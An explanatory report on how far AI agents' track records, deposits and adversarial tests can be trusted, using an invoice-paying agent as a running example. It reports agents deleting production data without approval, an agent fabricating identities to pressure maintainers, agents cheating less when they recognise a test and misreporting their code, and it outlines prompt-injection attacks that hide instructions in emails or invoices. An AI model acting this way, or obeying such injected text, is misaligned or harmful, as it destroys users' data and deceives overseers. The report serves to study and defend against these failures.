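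The opposite problem arises when operators withdraw agents with bad records. Suppose an operator launches 20 copies of an agent under different names, and each fails severely once in 400 jobs on average. After 1,200 jobs each, there is a 64% chance that at least one copy has a clean record. The operator can then withdraw the others and advertise the lucky one. This requires no fake jobs, and all 20 copies earn fees in the meantime.

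A client who knew about the other 19 could allow for them. If k agents all have a failure rate of p, the chance that at least one has a clean record is at most k × (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a new upper bound of about

ln(20k)/n

If a single agent completes n transactions without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. If an operator starts 20 copies of an agent and keeps one with a clean record, the bound is about 6/n. After 1,200 clean transactions, that is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 400. The same selection happens without any bad intent when a marketplace removes agents after a serious complaint, or when their operators give up. To calculate the bound, a client needs to know how many agents started out, so the marketplace has to keep the failed ones in its public records.

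### Two agents that deleted data

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task, it wiped the data to "fix" an issue, without anyone's approval. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours.

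The company's founder, Jer Crane, put much of the blame on Railway, its cloud provider. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* lists three weaknesses: Railway didn't ask for confirmation before destructive actions, it kept backups on the same volume as the original data, and its access tokens could carry blanket permissions. Crane said in ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* that the most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. TechRadar reports that Railway's chief executive then helped restore the data within an hour.

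PocketOS had already used the agent for various system support tasks, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. None of these reports gives the number of tasks, but even 1,000 clean ones would have given an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 333. A record from all of Cursor's users would be much longer. If the agent wiped a database once in ten million tasks, it would have a 90% chance of completing a million tasks without wiping one. But if users gave it ten million tasks a month, they would still lose about one database a month.

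A longer record might not have helped PocketOS much, because other users' jobs took place under different conditions. An agent that sends a command to delete a database does no damage if its access token doesn't permit deletion, or if a person has to confirm the command first. The job may then enter the record as a success. To learn how the agent would behave with full access and no confirmation step, PocketOS would have needed records of blocked commands, or of jobs at companies with equally weak protection.

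TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another case, in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files in September 2026. The trade publication SC Media UK attributes the loss to a mistake with Windows junctions in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another folder, so a program that carelessly deletes its contents can destroy files it was never meant to touch. If one job in 10,000 involved a junction, an agent would have an 89% chance of completing 1,200 jobs without encountering one, so it could have a perfect record even if it would fail on every job that involved one.

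In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. A list like this can help a firm decide which kinds of accident to prepare for. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate without also knowing how many jobs agents completed without causing damage.

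## Does the record still apply when the agent changes or has a reason to cheat?

The upper bound of one severe failure in 400 jobs assumes that the agent doing the next job is the same one that did the last 1,200. The record is a poor guide if the operator switches to a newer AI model. The marketplace still shows the same name, score and 1,200 jobs, but nobody has seen the new model process an invoice. The record is also a poor guide if the software stays the same but clients start sending much larger invoices, and the operator realises that stealing one payment would bring in more than years of $2 fees.

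### What can change behind a name

An agent consists of a model, standing instructions (the prompt), tools and an owner, and any of these can change while the name stays the same. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, web address, model or software version, payment account, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 identity ties the record only to a numbered token, whose owner can edit the file that describes the agent.

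The owner can also sell the token, and the record with it. In the first draft of ERC-8004, from August 2025, De Rossi and colleagues mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction. The current version uses ERC-721, the usual format for unique digital items traded on Ethereum, which lets owners transfer an agent's identity.

One safeguard applies when an agent's identity is transferred. Quicknode explains that each identity has two addresses, one for the token's owner and one for the account the agent uses to act and pay. According to RNWY, a company that publishes trust scores for agents, a transfer automatically clears the second address, and the new owner has to prove control of a new one. This stops the new owner from passing off the seller's account as their own, but it doesn't show that the new owner will run the same software or treat clients as well.

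A client could check whether a token has changed hands, because transfers appear on the public ledger, where Xiong and colleagues collected them for their study. But many transfers are harmless. RNWY's examples are the sale of an AI business and corporate acquisitions. Brickken, which registers agents for its customers, holds the agents' tokens by default. If a customer later takes custody of a token, the ledger shows a transfer even though the agent hasn't changed.

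Control can also change without a visible transfer. *ERC-8217*, a draft Ethereum standard, lets an owner attach an agent's identity to another token, such as a collectible. Whoever buys the collectible then controls the agent, while the ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same. An owner could also sell the secret keys to the account that holds the agent's identity token. RNWY recommends tokens that can't be transferred, and expects owners not to sell their keys because the same keys control their other assets. But an operator who planned to sell agents could open a separate account for each one.

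Thieves can also take over an account and, with it, the account's record. In 2026, an AI agent worked through a contributor's account at Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. The news site It's FOSS reports that the agent submitted a faulty change to Fedora's installer and kept answering a maintainer's objections until the maintainer accepted it. The installer's team reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. The account's owner said someone else had obtained the login details.

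### Reset, discount or retest

A marketplace that learns that an agent has changed can reset the agent's record to zero, give its old jobs less weight, or keep the record and test the new version.

Resetting the record at each update is safe for clients, but it makes it hard for operators who update often to build a long record. The invoice agent does 200 jobs a month, so with monthly updates it would never have more than 200 jobs on its record. The table shows the most evidence it could build up under each policy if it never had a severe failure. The bounds are rules of thumb because nobody knows how well the old version's jobs predict the new version's performance.

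| Policy at each monthly update | Most jobs that can count | Upper bound on severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| Reduce the weight of earlier jobs to a quarter | 267 | 1 in 89 |
| Reduce the weight of earlier jobs by a tenth | 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
| Keep all jobs at full weight | No limit | Keeps falling |

The firm in the earlier example needed 3,750 clean jobs before the agent was worth hiring. Under the first three policies, an operator who updated the agent monthly could never reach that number, however good the agent was. The operator could stop updating, which would leave the agent without security fixes, or update without telling anyone.

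Hidden changes are hard to catch. De Rossi and colleagues' first draft allows for agents that run on secure hardware, which can certify what program is running. But if the program sends each invoice to a model on another company's computers, the certificate doesn't cover that model, and the company might change it without the operator noticing.

Retesting is fairer to honest operators. The marketplace could run the new version on the 1,200 old invoices, with payments switched off, and compare its decisions with the audited ones. If the new version made no severe errors, it would have its own upper bound of 1 in 400 for the same mix of work, without a six-month wait. Clients would have to let the marketplace keep their invoices, and the operator must not be able to tune the agent to them. The old invoices may contain hardly any forgeries, so testers would also have to repeat the 500 attacks.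 Ten attacks succeeded against the old version, and about 20 would have to succeed against the new one before the marketplace could be confident that it was worse.

### An email tool that began copying messages

A change in a tool can be even harder to notice than a change of model. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a package that lets AI assistants send email, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Koi found that the first 15 versions its developer published on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, worked properly, and that version 1.0.16 added a single line to blind-copy the messages. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version.

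The *postmark-mcp* tool had fifteen clean releases before it turned malicious, but they covered only about two days. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer first uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* page also dates version 1.0.9 to the middle of that month. Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

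The package also copied the code and name of an official tool from Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark says it was not involved. Some users may have relied more on Postmark's name than on the package's own history.

The added line of code is well established, but the amount of harm isn't. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated from this that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. That may be too high, because The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads and one organisation can download a package many times. The motive is also unknown, as the developer deleted the package and didn't answer Koi's questions. Postmark's statement describes a deliberate plan to build trust first, while Koi says the developer may have had money troubles or accepted an offer. The two-day wait fits a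 plan better than a change of heart, but it isn't proof of a plan.

If the invoice agent had used this package to notify suppliers of payments, its model, prompt and owner would have stayed the same. The emails would still have arrived and clients would have accepted the jobs, so its score would have kept rising while an outsider read its messages. A marketplace that retests agents after every change would therefore have to track changes to their tools too.

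### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

An operator who cheats can abandon the agent's name and start again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects a community where new names are free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and can see the history attached to each other's names. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. In every round, some players leave for good and new ones replace them.

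When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and nobody gains by cheating. This no longer works if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and be treated like any other newcomer. So newcomers have to be worse off than players with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers cooperate anyway to earn veteran status.

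The dues have to be at least 1 point, which is what a player can gain by cheating once. If a tenth of the players leave each round and the community is large, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The community then loses about 5% of the points it would earn with full cooperation, and genuine newcomers bear that loss although they have done nothing wrong.

A gentler rule, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, works only if nobody makes mistakes. In a large community somebody makes one in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always be under suspicion. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once occasional mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues. Veterans must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and return as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let veterans gain some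 of what newcomers lose.

In a marketplace, newcomers usually pay their dues through lower prices or less work. For example, buyers paid John Swanson's new eBay accounts 8.1% less. A good new agent will therefore look like a bad bargain to its operator for a while, and some operators won't wait for it to build a record.

Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee for each name. This would let clients trust newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poorer honest players. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" names, which an intermediary issues only once to each person in each community. With a method called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify a name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It knows who has a name but not which name they have. This would make whitewashing much harder without exposing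 anyone's identity. However, an operator might get around it by registering several companies, and could still sell a name along with its secret key.

### When cheating pays

*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta and colleagues, models the choice from the operator's side. An agent's reputation has a level and a maturity, each between 0 and 1. In the paper's numerical examples, the amount of business an agent gets is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.25 gets half the maximum. After each period of honest work, the level moves towards the latest ratings and the maturity towards the recent amount of activity.

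In each period, the operator either works honestly or steals part of the money passing through the agent and starts again with a poor reputation. Honesty is the better choice if

(θ − κ)v − R + βV(new) ≤ (f − aκ)v − c + βV(next)

The left side is what cheating brings in and the right side is what honesty brings in. The symbols mean the following:

- v is the money the agent handles in a period, θ is the share the operator could steal, and f is the share it earns in fees.
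- κ is the deposit as a share of v, which the operator loses by cheating, and a is the cost per period of tying up each dollar of it.
- R is the cost of starting again, and c is the cost of doing good work.
- V(new) and V(next) are the values of all future business after starting again and after continuing honestly. β is the value today of a dollar one period later.

Suppose each period is a month for the invoice agent, and each invoice is for $1,000. At 200 invoices a month, the agent handles $200,000 and earns 0.2% of that, or $400. If we ignore deposits and running costs for now, and value a dollar next month at 99 cents today, fees of $400 a month forever are worth $40,000. Under a new name, the agent would get only 20 invoices a month, worth $3,960 in future fees. Registering a new company and passing clients' security checks would cost $10,000.

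If the operator could steal 5% of a month's payments before anyone noticed, cheating would bring in $10,000 − $10,000 + $3,960 = $3,960, a tenth of what honesty is worth. But if the operator could steal 30%, cheating would bring in $60,000 − $10,000 + $3,960 = $53,960, more than honesty would, and the agent's excellent record would not stop its operator from taking the money.

### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

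A better reputation brings more business, so the operator has more future fees to lose. But it also gives the operator access to more money. The table shows the same calculation for agents that handle different amounts.

| Payments per month | Value of honesty | Value of stealing 5% | Value of stealing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | −$3,540 | $8,960 |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $3,960 | $53,960 |
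| $400,000 | $80,000 | $13,960 | $113,960 |

If the operator can steal only 5%, honesty becomes more attractive as the agent grows. At 30%, the small agent stays honest, but the medium one doesn't, and the large one has the most to gain from cheating.

In this example, growth makes cheating more tempting if the operator can steal more than 20% of the payments, because each extra dollar of monthly payments adds a fifth of a cent to monthly fees, which is worth 20 cents over the agent's whole future. In general, when reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit, temptation rises with reputation if the share the operator can steal, θ, is greater than the value of future fees per dollar handled each period, f/(1 − β). In Gatta and colleagues' main examples, the operator can steal 70% and earns 6%. If a dollar loses 5% of its value each period, future fees are worth 120% of the money handled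 in one period, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. At a 10% loss, future fees are worth only 60%, and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

This problem especially affects agents that handle payments for a tiny fee. The invoice agent handles 500 times its fee, whereas a programmer's agent that charges $100 for $100 worth of code can steal little more than the price of the job.

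On the same figures, an honest buyer would pay up to $40,000 for the invoice agent's identity, because that is what the future fees are worth. A buyer who planned to steal 30% of one month's payments would pay up to $60,000, so a dishonest buyer could outbid an honest one for a good record. However, allowing sales also gives an operator who is about to retire, and has no future fees to protect, a reason to behave if the name will sell for a good price. Friedman and Resnick cite a model of this incentive by Steven Tadelis.

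### How quickly a cheat can recover

The example assumes that an agent with a new name stays small forever. The simplified model that Gatta and colleagues solve exactly makes the same assumption, although their full model lets reputation recover. If after a year the new agent was back to 200 invoices a month, starting again would be worth about $35,600 instead of $3,960. The operator would then gain from any theft above about $14,400, rather than about $46,000. Cheap fake reviews and payments could speed up that recovery.

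An agent with a long record can sometimes cheat without needing a new name afterwards. If the marketplace used the beta formula, one theft after 1,200 jobs would lower the invoice agent's score only from 0.994 to 0.993. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that keeps its name after cheating with one that has to start again. In their numerical results, operators generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations when they had to start again. A marketplace therefore has to remove an agent after a proven theft instead of relying on its score.

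An episode from early 2026 suggests how quickly an AI agent might build a new reputation. The security company Socket drew attention to Kai Gritun, an AI agent on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores*, the agent proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects within days of opening its account. Socket called this "reputation farming" and worried about attacks like the one on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. In that attack, a contributor earned the maintainer's trust over a long period before planting a back door, which was discovered in 2024.

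No such attack by Kai Gritun has come to light. A CSO Online article reposted on longform.social reported that the account's activity was not malicious and had passed human review, and Socket accepted that the projects had benefited. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Its 103 proposals would look the same whether it was building trust for a later attack or its owner was advertising a business by doing useful work.

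### What a deposit can and can't do

A deposit can deter cheating when reputation alone isn't enough. When the invoice agent's operator could steal 30%, cheating was worth $13,960 more than honesty. A deposit slightly above that amount would make honesty the better choice, provided it cost nothing to hold. It would be much less than the $60,000 at risk, because a cheating operator would also lose future fees and have to pay to start again.

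However, tying up the deposit costs the operator whatever that money could have earned elsewhere. If that cost were 0.1% a month, an honest operator would lose some income too, and the deposit would have to rise to about $15,300. At 1% a month, an honest operator would over time lose about as much by holding the deposit as a cheat would lose by forfeiting it, so the deposit would do almost nothing to deter cheating. Gatta and colleagues find that above this point (where a exceeds 1 − β), a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for a busy agent. In the simplified model, a larger deposit never turns an honest operator into a cheat, but only because they assume that holding a deposit always costs less than the fees it allows the operator to earn. They suggest paying interest on deposits to reduce this cost.

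Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. In Gatta and colleagues' model, when operators are assumed never to cheat, a larger deposit makes good work less profitable, so operators put in less effort. Effort also falls as ratings rise, because there is less left to gain, but it increases as the record gets longer, because more clients then respond to a good rating. The paper derives these results from theory and doesn't test them on real agents.

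A deposit also requires someone to decide when an operator has cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees because they don't require a judge. De Rossi and colleagues' first draft of ERC-8004 leaves penalties to other systems, so registering an agent under it doesn't by itself put any money at risk.

### Dishonest operators and unreliable models

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent as a single decision-maker that weighs future income against an immediate gain. That describes an operator fairly well, but an AI model can also misbehave without its operator planning it, perhaps because a larger or harder job leads it to take shortcuts it didn't take on small ones.

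In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity evaluation (Gooding, *UK Cyber Test*). One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainers. The testers had not set out to cheat anyone, and the model had no deposit or future fees to lose.

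The rule of three can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate if that rate is steady. It doesn't apply to planned theft, because an operator who intends to steal after job 1,200 will produce the same 1,200 clean jobs as an honest one. Model failures and planned theft also call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Operator who plans to steal | Model that behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after each change | Little help, because the operator can pass the test and steal later | Helps, unless the model recognises the test |
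| Deposit | Deters theft if it is large enough | Helps only by giving the operator a reason to test the model |
| One lasting identity per operator | Makes starting again harder | Helps only by giving the operator a reason to fix the model |
| Limits on what the agent can pay | Reduces both the temptation and the loss | Reduces the loss |

Only the limits directly address both problems. In the online discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, developers announced a draft called ERC-8226, under which a person or firm with a verified identity authorizes an agent to act for a fixed time and up to a fixed amount. A firm could apply the same idea to the invoice agent by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. If this cut the share the operator could steal from 30% to 5%, honesty would be worth $36,040 more to the operator than cheating, even without a deposit. The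 approval requirement would also stop a faulty model from paying a new fraudster, unless the approver made the same mistake.

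## What do adversarial tests show that a production record cannot, and what do they miss?

The invoice agent's 1,200 clean jobs may not include a single forged invoice. If one real invoice in 1,000 were a forgery, the agent would need 500,000 jobs to face as many attacks as its testers tried before release. At 200 jobs a month, that would take more than 200 years. Testers can run attacks without waiting for real fraud. They can also repeat an attack with and without a safeguard to find out whether it helps, which a record of past jobs can't show.

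### How testers attack an agent

Much of this testing concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model, gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages. When a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent may follow the hidden text as if the user had written it. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. For the invoice agent, the hidden text would be in an invoice and would name the fraudster's bank account.

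Testers have to make several choices, and each one affects the result. The last column adds some invented details to the invoice agent's test.

| Choice | Options | The invoice agent's test |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Anything from a leaked password to a large payment | A payment to an account that isn't on the order |
| Attacker's access | From watching what the agent does to inspecting the model's internal calculations | Testers saw only whether the agent paid |
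| Kind of attack | Fixed in advance, or revised after each failure | Fixed in advance |
| Number of tries | From one to hundreds per scenario | One for each of 500 invoices |
| Scoring | Whether the agent must also finish its proper task | Any payment to the wrong account counts |

Scoring can differ even within one study. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs a user's request with something an attacker wants done. Automated attacks succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, but human competitors also had to get the agent to complete the user's request. That standard is harder to meet and closer to a successful fraud, since a user may notice that an agent has abandoned its work.

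### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Testers write fixed attacks before they see how the agent responds, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps revising the attack based on the agent's responses, as a determined fraudster would.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack against each of several defences, using the same tasks. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks.

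Other studies found even weaker defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one in which adaptive attacks got past each of eight defences more than half the time, and reports that Nasr and colleagues had a success rate above 90% against twelve. It attributes both results to attackers who could inspect the model's calculations or work out exactly what a defence lets through. A fraudster could rarely inspect a commercial model's calculations, but could hire the invoice agent at $2 a job and practise on it. Fifty practice invoices would cost $100, and accepting the work each time would also improve the agent's record.

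*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI system to try to make models reveal secrets. The attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a program that blocks payments to any account outside an approved list. This would be harder than filtering for a known secret, because real suppliers do change banks.

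An adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a way to train models against prompt injection and describes an attempt to test it with a program that improves its attacks by learning which ones do better. Against most of the models and defences, every attack scored zero, so the program had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that these scores aren't evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

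### Two public competitions

Public competitions give developers many more attackers than a single testing team does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) report on two large competitions.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
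| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attempts | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The overall shares are similar, but success rates varied widely by attack method and by model. In 2025, competitors succeeded 27.1% of the time on average when they hid instructions in third-party material, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. For prohibited actions, the category closest to paying a fraudster, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. In 2026, competitors succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

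These percentages depend on how attempts are counted and which attacks are included. The 2025 paper gives an overall average of 12.7%, nearly four times the share of attempts that succeeded in the table, so it must count or average attempts differently. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% in the 2026 competition, but 4.7% for a single try on a benchmark of strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The competition rate includes competitors' experiments and early failures, which a benchmark can leave out.

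Competitors' incentives also differ from a fraudster's. Nasr and colleagues offered a first prize of $8,000 in their contest, and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A fraudster who got the invoice agent to pay one $10,000 invoice would earn more than the first prize, and would have no reason to keep the attack short.

### Results for recent models

The system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has some of the most detailed figures for a recent model, although Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. One test used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had chosen the attacks from its competitions because they worked against several models. A single try succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. The lowest success rate against another company's model was 9.2% after 15 tries, and most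 were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1 did much worse against attackers that had been trained in advance. To test coding agents, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each one. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker with longer training and a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The safeguards in the last column check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

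| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A buyer's choice between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 could depend on which results they saw, because Opus 5 did better against the earlier attacker and Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger one. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic threat. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each extra try makes them more likely to be noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), from later in September, reports that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests.

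The figures for Fable 5.1 also describe more than one model. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself. The 9.26% is therefore a fair measure of what a user of the product would have got, but not of Fable 5.1 on its own. An operator who built an invoice agent on Fable 5.1 would need to know how often the filter would send invoices to Opus 4.8.

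### What repeated tries do

Even a low success rate can favour an attacker who keeps trying. If each attack on the invoice agent has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Published results usually rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares some of them with what independent attempts would give. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5 from Anthropic's card. In the Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 tests, the agent operated a computer through its screen.

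| Model | Success rate per try | Broken after repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.5% | 6 of 14 scenarios after 200 | 99% |

With Fable 5, about 70 of 2,800 tries succeeded, all in six scenarios. In each of the other eight, all 200 tries failed. An attacker who finds a weak spot can use it repeatedly, and repeated failures against a strong defence can all have the same cause.

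The invoice agent's 2% could hide the same pattern. Suppose its 500 attacks were ten kinds of forgery, with 50 examples of each, and all ten successes came from one kind, which therefore worked 20% of the time. At those rates, a fraudster who chose one kind at random and sent 50 examples would have only a 10% chance of success. Sending five of each kind would raise it to 67%, and a fraudster who already knew which kind works would have an 89% chance with just ten invoices. The test report should therefore list the successes by kind of attack, which would also show the operator what to fix.

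Adaptive attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from each failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the automated attacker extracted every secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds.

A firm that received 50 forged invoices in a week would probably notice, but a fraudster could send one to each of 50 firms that use the same agent. If the invoices were identical, the attempts would be far from independent, since an invoice that fooled the agent at one firm would probably fool it at many others.

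### What a success rate is not

The 2% is the success rate of 500 attacks that testers chose. Nearly all of the invoice agent's jobs are ordinary invoices, so the 2% doesn't imply that the agent will pay a fraudster in 24 of every 1,200 jobs. To turn the success rate into a rate per job, a firm would also need the exposure rate.

The choice of attacks also affects the attack success rate. The rate would have been 1% if the testers had added 500 old attacks that the agent already blocks, and 20% if they had tried only the weak kind of forgery in the example above. Success rates are therefore most useful for comparing agents, or versions of one agent, that have faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

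A test result also goes out of date as attackers find new methods. When Opus 5 came out, the attack success rate against it after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September system card, the rate was 4.8%, and the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to keep its filters on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

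New models have an advantage on such a benchmark, because competitors designed the attacks for older ones. Anthropic says that models used in the competitions typically do worse, and it now leaves them out of the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published figures are then for models that competitors haven't yet been able to study. Attacks also don't always carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked against the open model Qwen but against none of the closed models.

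Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of attack in the test. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards resisted all ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. By the rule of three, 1,100 attempts without a success give a 95% upper bound of 0.27% on the attack success rate. Because attempts within a scenario are similar, counting each scenario as one trial is safer, and this raises the bound to 2.7%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like these, which Anthropic developed by testing an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

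### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often the model's written reasoning during the task discussed how someone would oversee or grade its work.

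| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29.1% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A forged invoice from a made-up supplier, sent to an agent with an empty bank account, might be just as easy to recognize as a test.

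But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working, or behave differently if it does. There is some evidence that behaviour does change. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of AI models' alignment. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers, which made it look more capable than it was.

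*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect directly in a small experiment. peralice gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative because the work took a couple of days and these figures come from one artificial task. If they hold up, a test that was informative about Fable 5.1 could be misleading about Fable 5.2.

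peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest, and the few runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating looked like grading errors. On closer inspection, the model had given a false account of the numbers in its own code. Testers who score an invoice agent should likewise check where the money went, and not rely on the agent's explanation.

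Anthropic's own measurements don't show how much it matters when a model recognises a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, the version for approved users, and found that in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this seemed to affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed. The model might have refused something harmful that it would otherwise have done, or taken a risk because it thought nothing was real.

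The invoice agent's testers could copy peralice's method by rerunning the 500 attacks with an added line that says they are a test. If ten attacks succeeded without the line and only two with it, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the firm should distrust the lower figure. Equal results would be less informative, because the agent might have ignored the line or might have recognised the forged invoices as tests both times.

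### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations. In the table above, GPT-5.2 labelled replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones.

Williams and colleagues checked how closely these replays predicted the rate of misbehaviour after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they also compared the replay with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but on average it was no better. It was more useful for the kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer for 8 of 11.

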